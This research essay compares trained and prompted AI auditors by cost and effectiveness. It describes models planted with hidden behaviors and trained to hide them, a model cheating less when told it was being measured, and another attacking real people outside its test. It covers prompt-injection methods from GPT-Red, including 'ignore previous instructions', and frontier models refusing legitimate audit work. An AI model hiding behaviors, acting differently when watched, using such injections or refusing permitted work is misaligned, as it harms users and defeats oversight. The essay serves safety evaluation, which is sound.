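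Under the ski-rental rule, named after the choice between renting skis and buying them, the laboratory starts with prompted audits and trains an auditor only once it has spent F on them. If the two auditors are equally good and training works the first time, the total cost is at most twice that of the best plan made with perfect foresight. In the $70 case, the laboratory would train after 70 prompted audits. It would also have a record of prompts that worked, which it could use in training.

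Falling prices are a reason to count only audits expected soon. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year, or by a factor of 27 in a weighted average that excludes an outlier. At the slower rate, the price of a prompted audit would fall from $1 to five cents in about 11 months. The actual decline may be much slower, since a laboratory auditing new flagship models must pay the current price for the target's responses.

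The table shows how n* changes when one quantity changes and the others stay at c_p = $1, c_t = $0.05 and equal success rates. Values of n* are rounded up to whole audits.

| Change | n* if F = $70 | n* if F = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 10,527 |
| Training cost F doubles | 148 | 21,053 |
| Prompted audit costs $2 | 36 | 5,129 |
| Prompted audit costs $0.50 | 156 | 22,223 |
| Trained audit costs nothing | 70 | 10,000 |
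| Trained audit costs $0.50 | 140 | 20,000 |
| Trained auditor succeeds twice as often as the prompted one | 36 | 5,129 |
| Trained auditor succeeds half as often | 156 | 22,223 |
| Trained auditor succeeds one-twentieth as often | Never pays | Never pays |
| Full retraining for 12 target versions (total audits) | 885 | 126,316 |
| One training run serves 10 behaviors (audits of each) | 8 | 1,053 |

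## Which approach finds more for the same money?

No published study appears to have compared a trained auditor with a prompted frontier agent at equal spending. Indirect evidence suggests that training finds more for the same money when a laboratory can describe the behavior and the behavior is very hard to elicit from the target. Prompting works better when nobody knows what to look for, because training requires a score to improve, and a laboratory can't score a behavior it hasn't identified.

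### What a fair test needs

Researchers should test both auditors on the same targets and plant the hidden behaviors in those targets, so that they know the right answers. They should also give both auditors the same information about the behavior at the start, so that both do the same job.

A comparison at equal spending has to count training, including failed runs, and the time people spend writing instructions. The result will also depend on the size of the budget. In the earlier examples, a training run costs $200, each audit with the trained auditor costs five cents, and each prompted audit costs $1. With $150, a laboratory can run 150 prompted audits but cannot train an auditor. With $1,000, it can either run 1,000 prompted audits or train an auditor and run 16,000 short audits with it. A fair test would therefore compare the two approaches at several budgets.

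The comparison should count distinct, confirmed findings, because counting successful prompts would favor an auditor that repeats one trick. To confirm a finding, someone has to reproduce the behavior and check that the judge was right about it.

The cost of checking flags can reverse which approach finds more for the same money. Suppose a trained auditor costs five cents per flagged response and one flag in ten is correct, while a prompted agent costs $3 per flag and eight in ten are correct. Before any checking, each real finding costs 50 cents with the trained auditor and $3.75 with the prompted agent. If a person spends $10 worth of time checking each flag, those costs rise to $100.50 and $16.25.

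### What AuditBench measured

AuditBench comes closest to these conditions. Its targets have known hidden behaviors and are the same for every auditor, but all of its auditors are prompted and their spending is not equal.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behavior, they trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it.

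The researchers then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method used only examples of good concealment, while the stricter one, KTO, also penalized examples of confession. The combinations gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 targets. Before this training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

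The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most versions it had one more tool. It examined each target 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
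| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Responses steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues plain text with no chat format around it. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of its own reply. Prefilling forces the target's reply to begin with chosen words. All three can reveal things the target has learned to hide in ordinary conversation.

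The tools helped only when a second copy of Haiku wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and ran them all on the target. On its own, the investigator hardly used them, and it never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The second copy wrote many varied prompts cheaply, which is close to what a trained auditor does, so these results may also support combining the two approaches.

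The helper made a difference, for example, with targets that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely detected this in ordinary chat. With user sampling and the helper, the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different companies and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another.

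### What AuditBench implies about cost

Sheshadri and colleagues give no prices. The investigator's 25,000 output tokens would cost 63 cents at Opus 4.7's price and less at Haiku's. Rereading the conversation and running the target and the helper would cost extra.

That extra cost differs between tools. One call to the helper can produce 100 responses of up to 128 tokens each, or 12,800 tokens in total, while using very few of the investigator's 25,000 tokens. The table therefore compares success rates at equal investigator output, not equal cost. The best tool's success rate of 58.0% is 1.63 times the baseline of 35.5%, so the tool lowers the cost per success if it adds less than 63% to the cost of a run.

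Petri's transcripts were probably not worth their cost in this experiment. The researchers ran 106 scenarios three times on each target, which produced about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns. Spread over 16 investigations, that adds about 20 conversations to each, and the success rate fell. The standard scenarios mostly offer opportunities for sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviors. Investigators that read the summaries also questioned the target about a third as often as those without them.

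But the transcripts did help with some behaviors. The investigator identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. It identified a strong concern about animal welfare in 37 runs with them and 60 without. If runs were independent, one run with transcripts and one without would together find each of these behaviors about 85% of the time on average, compared with 73% for two runs without transcripts. A weaker auditor can therefore be worth paying for if it finds behaviors that the stronger one misses.

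The targets' training mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and been trained to conceal with KTO. On this harder group, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with plain chat, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

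The best tool, text completion with the helper, also did better on targets trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on those two groups, but averaged only about 31% on the two trained on conversations. Comparing trained and prompted auditors on a single kind of target could easily give the wrong winner.

The ten guesses also make the investigator look cheaper than it would be in practice, because a laboratory that did not know the answer would have to check all of them. That means checking about 28 guesses per successful run at a success rate of 35.5%, or about 17 at 58.0%. If a person took ten minutes over each guess at $100 an hour, checking would cost about $470 or $290 per success, far more than the investigator's own writing costs.

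Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. But Haiku 4.5 was not a frontier model, so a stronger investigator might do better.

### Adding search to a prompted auditor

BLOOM-WILT, an extension of Bloom published in September 2026, gives a prompted auditor some of the feedback that a trained one gets, without changing its weights. It keeps Bloom's scenarios and judging and changes only the conversations with the target. After each conversation, the auditor sees the score, chooses a new strategy and tries the same scenario again.

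The table shows results for one behavior, encouraging self-harm instead of offering help, in the small open model Qwen3.5-4B. Each figure is the judge's average score over 100 scenarios, converted to a percentage, so 51% does not mean that 51 of the 100 conversations succeeded. All methods except the first used the same amount of computation.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
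| Token-by-token search for a better message (two methods) | 31.7%, 33.5% |
| Several conversations, keeping the best | 51.0% |
| Auditor revises its strategy | 66.2% |
| Steering the target's own sampling | 99.5% |
| Revising and steering together | 100.0% |

Revising the strategy raised the score from 51% to 66% without using more computation. A fair test should let the prompted auditor revise its strategy, since otherwise part of the trained auditor's advantage would come simply from having had feedback. Both token-by-token methods did worse than running several conversations and keeping the best, so a more elaborate search is not always better value.

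The method gets its near-perfect results by changing how the target generates replies. At each token, it computes the target's probabilities twice, once normally and once with an instruction to show the behavior. It combines the two sets, excludes tokens that the target would be very unlikely to use normally, and samples from the result. This requires the probabilities for every token and control over the sampling, which a text-only API does not provide.

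The auditor has not become more skillful in this case. Its messages can stay the same while the replies get worse. Adding the revised strategies to steering raised the score by only half a percentage point. A trained auditor could use the same steering, so the result does not favor either approach.

Steering can still help find rare failures. Suppose a harmful reply depends on ten word choices, and the target would normally pick the harmful option 40% of the time at each one. No single choice looks unlikely, but the whole reply would occur only about once in 9,500 conversations (0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001). Steering can produce it on the first attempt. A company with millions of users would want to know about such a reply, but a score of 100% would not measure how often it normally occurs.

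The experiment also suggests that a prompted auditor can be inexpensive. Gemma 4 26B, an open model that runs on a single GPU, worked as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an auditor, and the two models gave almost the same scores when used as judges. Running 100 scenarios with eight attempts each took about 50 minutes on two A6000 GPUs. Even at the hourly rate of $1.59 per GPU that Burzyński and colleagues paid for the faster A100, this would cost $2.65, or a third of a cent per three-turn conversation. That is about the same as the earlier estimate for one prompt from a trained 9B auditor, although that auditor's target was much larger.

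All four targets in the experiment had about 3 to 4 billion parameters. An open auditor that is good enough for models this small may be too weak for a frontier model, so Gemma may no longer match Claude on larger targets.

### Behaviors that somebody has already described

When a laboratory knows what it is looking for, it can write the judge's instructions and use its scores for training. Li and colleagues designed their auditors for this task. Padmakumar and colleagues' results from before and after training suggest that training helps most when the behaviors are close to those in the training set.

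Burzyński and colleagues make the clearest case for training on behaviors that are very hard to elicit. They chose requests for dangerous information on which a 9B auditor had failed in thousands of attempts. That auditor had been prepared only so that it would not refuse the task. After curriculum training, auditors of the same size had single-prompt success rates of 26% to 61% on the four behaviors chosen for gpt-oss-120b. Against Gemma, average success rates ranged from less than 1% to 50%, and some runs found nothing.

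Training may not have been the only affordable way to find an example. At 0.3 cents per attempt, the $70 spent on a training run would buy about 23,000 attempts with the untrained auditor. If the laboratory needs just one example, training is cheaper only if the untrained auditor succeeds less than once in 23,000 attempts. Training looks much better if the laboratory wants hundreds of examples, perhaps to train the target to refuse them. Burzyński and colleagues compared their trained auditors only with each other, so a frontier agent with many turns might also have succeeded much sooner.

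A frontier model may refuse to do auditing work, or its provider may block it. When Slater and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as an auditor to test whether coding agents would follow harmful instructions, the model's provider flagged the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them, except when the auditor also had a real codebase to look at. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to act as judge so often that they replaced it with three open models. A developer can avoid this by using an internal version of its own model without these safeguards, but an outside evaluator usually can't.

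Small open auditors refuse tasks too. In the single-behavior runs with a propensity bound, Burzyński and colleagues found that the auditor often still refused the task at the end of training. Preparing it not to refuse solved this, but still only one of three runs found any successful prompts. With an open model, though, the laboratory has the weights and can try to remove the refusals.

For described behaviors, the evidence favors training an auditor when the target resists strongly, the laboratory will use the auditor many times, and the new behaviors resemble the ones it was trained on. If a behavior is fairly easy to elicit, a prompted auditor that learns from its earlier attempts may find enough examples before a training run would finish.

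### Behaviors that nobody has named

An investigator looking for an unknown behavior has to notice something odd, guess what might explain it and test the guess. Anthropic's investigator agent did this with a model that recommended bottled water too often. It based its guess on the model's internal representations and confirmed it by asking the model questions. An auditor that turns a description into a prompt could have tested the same guess cheaply, but someone would have had to think of bottled water first.

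Sheshadri and colleagues also had a language model scan 11,060 AuditBench transcripts for strange behavior other than the planted kind. It found that some targets continued past the end of their replies and wrote the user's next message. A more targeted check found this in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models trained with KTO. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

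The transcripts already existed, so the scan cost little beyond running the model to read them. But it also raised false alarms. The researchers generated about 17,000 more responses to try to reproduce the other strange behaviors it had flagged, and each appeared less than 1% of the time. The original scoring would have given an investigator no credit for finding the real fault, because that fault was not one of the 14 planted behaviors. A fair comparison on unknown behaviors should also give credit for finding confirmed behaviors that the researchers did not plant.

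Almost all the evidence on open-ended discovery so far comes from prompted agents. This is partly because few people have trained auditors for the task, so it does not show that training would fail. A laboratory could train an investigator by planting behaviors in many models and rewarding each correct guess. AuditBench could already be used this way, but it has only 14 behaviors, and the investigator might learn to recognize those and little else. Each training attempt would also be a whole investigation, so the fixed cost would be far higher than for an auditor that writes single prompts.

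### What lowers the value of a finding

Any auditor that selects for high scores will also select for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly gives a high score to 2% of harmless conversations. If a prompted auditor tries each scenario eight times and keeps the best, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%. Training can make this worse, because the auditor may learn to exploit the mistake. Having a different judge recheck the top results costs little compared with the rest of the audit, and would catch mistakes that the two judges don't share.

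Unnatural prompts are another problem, since a developer has little reason to fix a response that no real user would cause. Trained auditors can learn to use odd wording unless the reward discourages it. Prompted agents usually write normal sentences but may invent an implausible situation. In BLOOM-WILT, the judge lowers the score when the auditor simply told the target to misbehave.

Greater realism reduced findings in an experiment by Slater and colleagues, as it had in Anthropic's work on Petri. They gave the auditor, Grok 4.5, a real codebase as inspiration for its tests of reward hacking. The judges' average realism rating rose from 6.8 to 8.3 with one target and from 6.3 to 7.5 with the other, but the reward hacking scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8, respectively. The earlier scores may have depended on artificial situations. Slater and colleagues also suggest that a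 codebase can restrict the auditor's choices, which would mean the behavior was still there but the auditor had become worse at finding it.

Some of the newest models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

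A model that considers whether it is being tested does not always act differently as a result. In its own automated audits, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal representations to identify when awareness of being in a test was connected to a particular choice. It found such a connection in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

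One small experiment suggests that telling a model its behavior is being measured can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that invited cheating. Adding a line saying that the environment measured agents' behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. If each audit cost $1 and these rates held, finding one case of cheating in Fable 5.2 would cost about $3 without the line and about $14 with it.

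A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a clean result much more than it weakens a finding of bad behavior. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers examined an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned test. In replications, the model often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated.

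It is hard to say which approach suffers more from this problem. A prompted agent that invents a whole office, with tools and emails, gives the target more chances to notice something false than a trained auditor that sends a single question, although a strangely worded jailbreak may immediately look like a test. Training could also reduce suspicion. If suspicion makes the target behave well, prompts that arouse it will earn low scores, and the auditor will learn to avoid them without anyone having to identify what made them suspicious. A prompted auditor that revises its strategy after each score could learn the same thing within a single audit.

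## Will better general models make trained auditors unnecessary?

Better general models will probably make light training unnecessary for behaviors that are easy to elicit. For harder behaviors, training helps even very strong models. When OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to attack other models, the trained model kept finding successful attacks on tasks where GPT-5.5 with only instructions stalled.

### The bitter lesson

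*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument that specialized systems do not last. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge of a domain "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. If the available computation were fixed, researchers could improve a system only by adding what they know about the problem. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

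The program that beat the chess champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In each field, adding human knowledge helped at first, then progress slowed, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning, the two kinds of method that Sutton thinks can use almost any amount of computation.

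People can apply this lesson to auditing in two opposite ways. On one reading, a trained auditor is the specialized system, and the work that goes into it is wasted once a better general model appears. On the other, reinforcement learning is the kind of learning Sutton recommends, and the human knowledge is in the prompted agent's hand-written seeds, scoring dimensions and instructions.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" contrasts learning and search with built-in knowledge. It does not compare broad systems with narrow ones, and the chess and Go programs that won could each play only one game. So the essay does not imply that a general model will beat a model trained for auditing.

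Sutton's argument doesn't clearly favor training either, because real auditors combine human knowledge with learning and search. People write the behavior descriptions and the judge's rules that a trained auditor learns from. A prompted agent gets its abilities from a great deal of learning, and it searches when it tries one approach after another. Sutton also accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term, so a laboratory that needs an auditor for the next six months could reasonably use a method that will be out of date in five years.

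### How much a more capable model helps

There is strong evidence that prompted auditors improve when the underlying model does. Panfilov and colleagues used 22 open models to attack 29 target models, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers followed four published jailbreak methods and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. Their average success rate rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general capability. Success fell rapidly against targets that scored above the strongest attacker's score of about 62%.

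Some of the success credited to hand-designed methods may come from the model running them. Crescendo, which leads up to a harmful request over several turns, did worse overall than two simpler methods when all three had the same number of queries. Panfilov and colleagues attribute its original success to using GPT-4, then a highly capable model, as the attacker.

They also give a formula for the effect of the gap between the two models. If a and t are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, written as fractions, the gap is

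δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

and the median trend across the targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

An attacker as capable as its target therefore succeeds on about 31% of requests. If the target's score rises from 60% to 90% and the attacker stays at 60%, the success rate falls to 2%. Replacing the attacker with a model that also scores 90% brings the success rate back to 31%. A laboratory with a prompted auditor can make that replacement by changing a setting, and it can keep all its seeds.

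All of these attackers worked from instructions, so the trend may not hold for trained ones. Panfilov and colleagues say their formula might not account for a weak model that training had made a much stronger attacker, but they add that trained attackers often work poorly on newer targets. Small trained auditors can succeed against larger targets, as Transluce's 8B auditors did against closed models. Li and colleagues trained a 1B auditor that elicited most harmful behaviors from an 8B target, but their 8B auditor elicited all of them, so capability still helped after training.

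Combining the formula with the results of Padmakumar and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how large an increase in general capability would match the effect of training. Training raised their auditor's success rate from 33.9% to 85% on the training goals, a gain of 2.40 on the logit scale, and from 20.9% to 29.4% on held-out goals, a gain of 0.45. Dividing these gains by 1.73 gives the equivalent increases in capability. For a model that scores 50% on MMLU-Pro, the gain on the training goals is equivalent to raising that score to 80%, while the gain on held-out goals is equivalent to raising it to only 57%.

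The table shows what this would mean for an auditor that scores 60% while its targets improve, assuming the gain from training stays the same.

| Target's score | Newest model, prompted | 60% model, prompted | 60% model, trained: training goals | 60% model, trained: held-out goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 31% | 83% | 42% |
| 75% | 31% | 12% | 60% | 18% |
| 90% | 31% | 2% | 18% | 3% |

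On the training goals, the old trained auditor would stay ahead of the newest prompted one until models scored about 86%. On held-out goals, it would fall behind at about 66%, which might take only one new release. These figures are only illustrative, because the two studies used different harmful requests and Panfilov and colleagues counted the best of up to 25 attempts rather than single prompts. The gain from training could also shrink as targets change. Still, new models would probably overtake a small auditor trained for general use much sooner on unfamiliar behaviors than on those it was trained on.

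General progress may also help auditors less than it helps programmers. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success was more closely related to its scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than to its scores on the science and engineering parts. They suggest that a good attacker needs persuasion and psychological insight. If so, a new model that is mainly better at mathematics might not be a much better auditor.

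METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also finds that general models are improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours. An auditor that could complete tasks this long could plan a series of experiments instead of a single conversation.

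METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task close to inventing an audit scenario, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. Time horizons therefore probably overstate how quickly prompted agents are improving at open-ended audits.

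### The example of programming contests

General models have already overtaken a specialized one in competitive programming. OpenAI prepared o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Saengja explains in *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming* that o1-ioi had extra reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It wrote 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, and a hand-designed procedure grouped and ranked them to choose which to submit.

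With 50 submissions, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions it would have scored 362, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's next general reasoning model, o3, scored 396 with at most 50 submissions and no hand-designed procedure.

The trend continued at the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where OpenAI's general models solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company had trained no model specifically for the contest and had used no special software to help choose the answers. OpenAI has since won an AtCoder contest by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder*.

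This is weaker evidence against trained auditors than it first appears, because OpenAI kept training its models to program. It did more reinforcement learning across a wider range of tasks, and a special version for one contest became unnecessary. Contest problems also suit this kind of training because a computer can check the answers. Checking whether an agent deleted a file it should have left alone is just as easy, but it is harder to check whether a model is subtly flattering its users.

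Security research may be a closer comparison, since it also involves searching a system for unknown flaws. OpenAI still trains specialized models for this work, and in November 2026 it introduced one that finds and confirms exploitable software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as a major leap in security research. OpenAI trained it to stay within limits researchers set, so specialized training can also control how a model uses its skill.

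### Training a frontier model as an auditor

Besides training a small auditor or prompting a large model, developers can train the large model. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, which it trained to find prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to trick the agent into doing something its user did not ask for.

Wallace and colleagues created the training exercises from ordinary tasks. For example, while a target is searching the web for a user, the exercise pauses and GPT-Red rewrites one search result. GPT-Red can test drafts on the target and revise them, but only the final version counts. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack is valid and achieves its goal, such as making the target send private data to an outsider. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its task.

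Both models learn at the same time, as in the self-play that Sutton credits for progress in Go. Early in training, GPT-Red told targets to ignore their previous instructions. Later it learned to write text that looks like the target's own reasoning, which the target then treats as its own conclusion. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had never seen this attack. This is good evidence for the reading of the bitter lesson that favors training, since GPT-Red learned the attack without a person's instructions.

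Wallace and colleagues also compared GPT-Red with a prompted GPT-5.5, the model they had trained it from. Both models tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios, with three independent runs each. Both attackers used the same software, which let them choose the order of the scenarios and carry lessons from one to the next. With the same number of attacker tokens, they did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

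The two models started with the same weights, so the difference must come from training. But the test covered only ten scenarios, and counting the attacker's tokens leaves out the very large cost of training. The comparison therefore does not show which approach finds more for the same total spending.

A second test used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as human competitors when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target, and much better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries to the target. Letting a prompted auditor test its drafts brings a large improvement by itself, so a laboratory that has only tried simple prompts should do this before paying for training.

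Better general models also make training more effective. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that more capable models help generate an attacker's goals, judge whether it has succeeded, and recognize whether its attacks are really different. A better starting model should also succeed for the first time sooner, and training has nothing to reinforce until it does.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) shows how this problem affects small attackers. Training against a weak target, such as GPT-4o mini, can work well, but the resulting attacker may still have no success against a frontier target such as GPT-5.6 Terra. The solution is to train against a series of increasingly strong targets, moving to each one only when the attacker already has some success against it. In the paper's experiments, this clearly outperformed earlier reinforcement learning methods for training attackers.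 The paper also suggests that such an attacker is a good starting point for training against newer models, so a laboratory might not have to start over with each release.

Transluce hopes to build specialized oversight systems that outpace general capabilities. GPT-Red shows that a specialized model can be ahead of the general model it came from. Staying ahead is harder, partly because developers use an auditor's findings to fix the target. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker. That may well work, but the developer would have to do new training for every generation.

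### Refusals and shared blind spots

A more capable model is a better auditor only if it does not refuse the task. Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned all 22 attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples before the experiment, because safety-trained models typically refuse such tasks. So the best evidence that prompted auditors are improving comes from models that had some special training, though only enough to stop them from refusing.

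If developers make their public models stricter, a new release could be more capable than the last but a worse auditor for outsiders, who rarely have access to versions without the usual refusals. Training an open model can avoid this problem. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately started with a safety-trained model and still made it an effective attacker.

Refusals matter much less for audits that involve nothing dangerous. Few models would refuse to ask leading questions about bullfighting, so an evaluator looking for flattery or false claims can usually rely on a prompted public model.

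A model may also overlook faults it shares with its target. If both learned from similar data, the auditor could treat a slanted answer as normal, and a judge from the same family might agree. Panfilov and colleagues mention that similarity between models could undermine oversight but do not test it. GPT-Red's success against other GPT models shows that being related to the target doesn't stop an auditor from finding prompt injections. But success there usually depends on something definite, such as whether the target ran a forbidden command, and shared opinions would be much harder to detect.

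Prompted auditors have an advantage here, because a laboratory can switch to another company's model at little cost. In the BLOOM-WILT experiment, for example, Gemma and Claude audited small targets equally well. Training alone doesn't solve the problem, since a trained auditor learns from the judge's scores and will ignore any fault the judge doesn't recognize.

### What developers do

Anthropic assesses each new Claude model with Petri, and it did not mention any special training for the auditor when it announced Petri 3.0. In the new version, users can adapt the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with the target's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. AISI has also made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

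OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues, who announced GPT-Red for OpenAI in July 2026, say that existing ways of attacking models did not scale and that OpenAI's latest models had reached the top of common robustness tests. OpenAI wanted safety methods that would improve along with its models. It was still using GPT-Red in September, when it reported that the system had found prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read one of these injections copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI plans to train future models to resist this.

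Google's practice is less clear, because Wallace and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on defending its Gemini models among earlier works that either prompted an attacker or trained one on narrow goals.

These choices reflect different needs more than different views about the future. Anthropic wants to check a new model for many tendencies, including some that are hard to define, and it regularly adds new ones. Prompts suit that work because a researcher can add a test by writing a paragraph. OpenAI wanted a great many attacks of one kind so that it could train its models to resist them, and a computer can often check whether such an attack has worked. One company could have reasons to use both. GPT-Red has had less training on conversations with several turns, which are the usual form of a Petri audit, so its results are weak evidence about whether training would improve Petri audits.

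Outside evaluators have fewer options. Constantin reports that OpenAI has refused to release GPT-Red because it considers the system too dangerous. Almost nobody else could afford to train an equivalent. An evaluator without that budget must either prompt a public model or train a small open one, the kind most likely to be overtaken by a new general model.

### Three meanings of "unnecessary"

People who predict that trained auditors will become unnecessary may mean that specialized training will stop improving results, that it will no longer be worth the money, or that developers will include it in the training of every model. Each prediction needs different evidence, and any one of them could come true without the other two.

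Training a specialized auditor still improves results on hard prompt injections, as the comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 shows. On easy ones, the two models did about equally well, so training may already add little. Nobody knows whether training still helps with open-ended investigation, because so few people have trained an auditor for it.

Training could stop being worth its price much sooner, even while it still improves results. A better general model raises the number of audits needed to break even, and it can also arrive before the laboratory has run that many. If a prompted model catches up six months after training, the laboratory in the $70 example, which broke even after 74 audits, would have to run about 13 audits a month to recover its money. With $10,000 of training costs and a break-even point of 10,527 audits, it would need about 1,755 a month. Few laboratories would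 run that many long investigations, but a developer that sends short prompts to every new version of a model could easily run more.

This calculation doesn't fit OpenAI's case, because OpenAI uses GPT-Red mainly to produce training data. Wallace and colleagues had some target models practice against prompted attackers and others against attackers trained alongside them. The targets that faced the trained attackers improved fastest and ended up the most robust. A company that sells a model to a very large number of users may consider that robustness worth the price of a training run, even if it never uses the attacker for a separate audit.

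Developers could also absorb auditing into general training, as happened with programming contests. OpenAI already has a way to turn ordinary training tasks into auditing exercises, which is much of the necessary work. It also mixed standard tasks into GPT-Red's training to preserve abilities such as following instructions. Developers could do the reverse and mix auditing exercises into a general training run, which might produce an ordinary model that audits well. Laboratories would then stop building separate auditors but would still train their general models to audit.

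Developers have a good reason to keep attack skills out of public models, because a model that is excellent at breaking into other AI systems would be dangerous to sell to everyone. OpenAI will therefore probably keep training attackers separately for as long as it keeps GPT-Red internal. The other skills an auditor needs, such as inventing a realistic office scenario or noticing that a model flatters its users, are harder to misuse, so developers would have little reason to exclude them. But these skills are also harder to score, so general training may improve them slowly.

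## When is a small, cheap auditor the right tool for a large sweep?

A small auditor is the right tool when a sweep needs more attempts than a laboratory could afford with a frontier model, but only if the small model can bring out the behavior at all. The clearest case is a search for very rare behavior.

### How many attempts a rare behavior takes

If a behavior occurs with probability p in each independent attempt, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when

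n ≈ 3/p

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Seeing a one-in-a-million behavior at least once, with 95% confidence, therefore takes about three million attempts. At the $0.53 per 256 rollouts that Burzyński and colleagues paid for evaluation, they would cost about $6,200. At $1 each, they would cost $3 million. An expensive target narrows the gap, since at one cent per response the target alone would cost $30,000 whichever auditor wrote the prompts.

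By the same rule, if 3,000 attempts find nothing, the rate is probably below one in 1,000, but the laboratory can't tell how far below. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a sample cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

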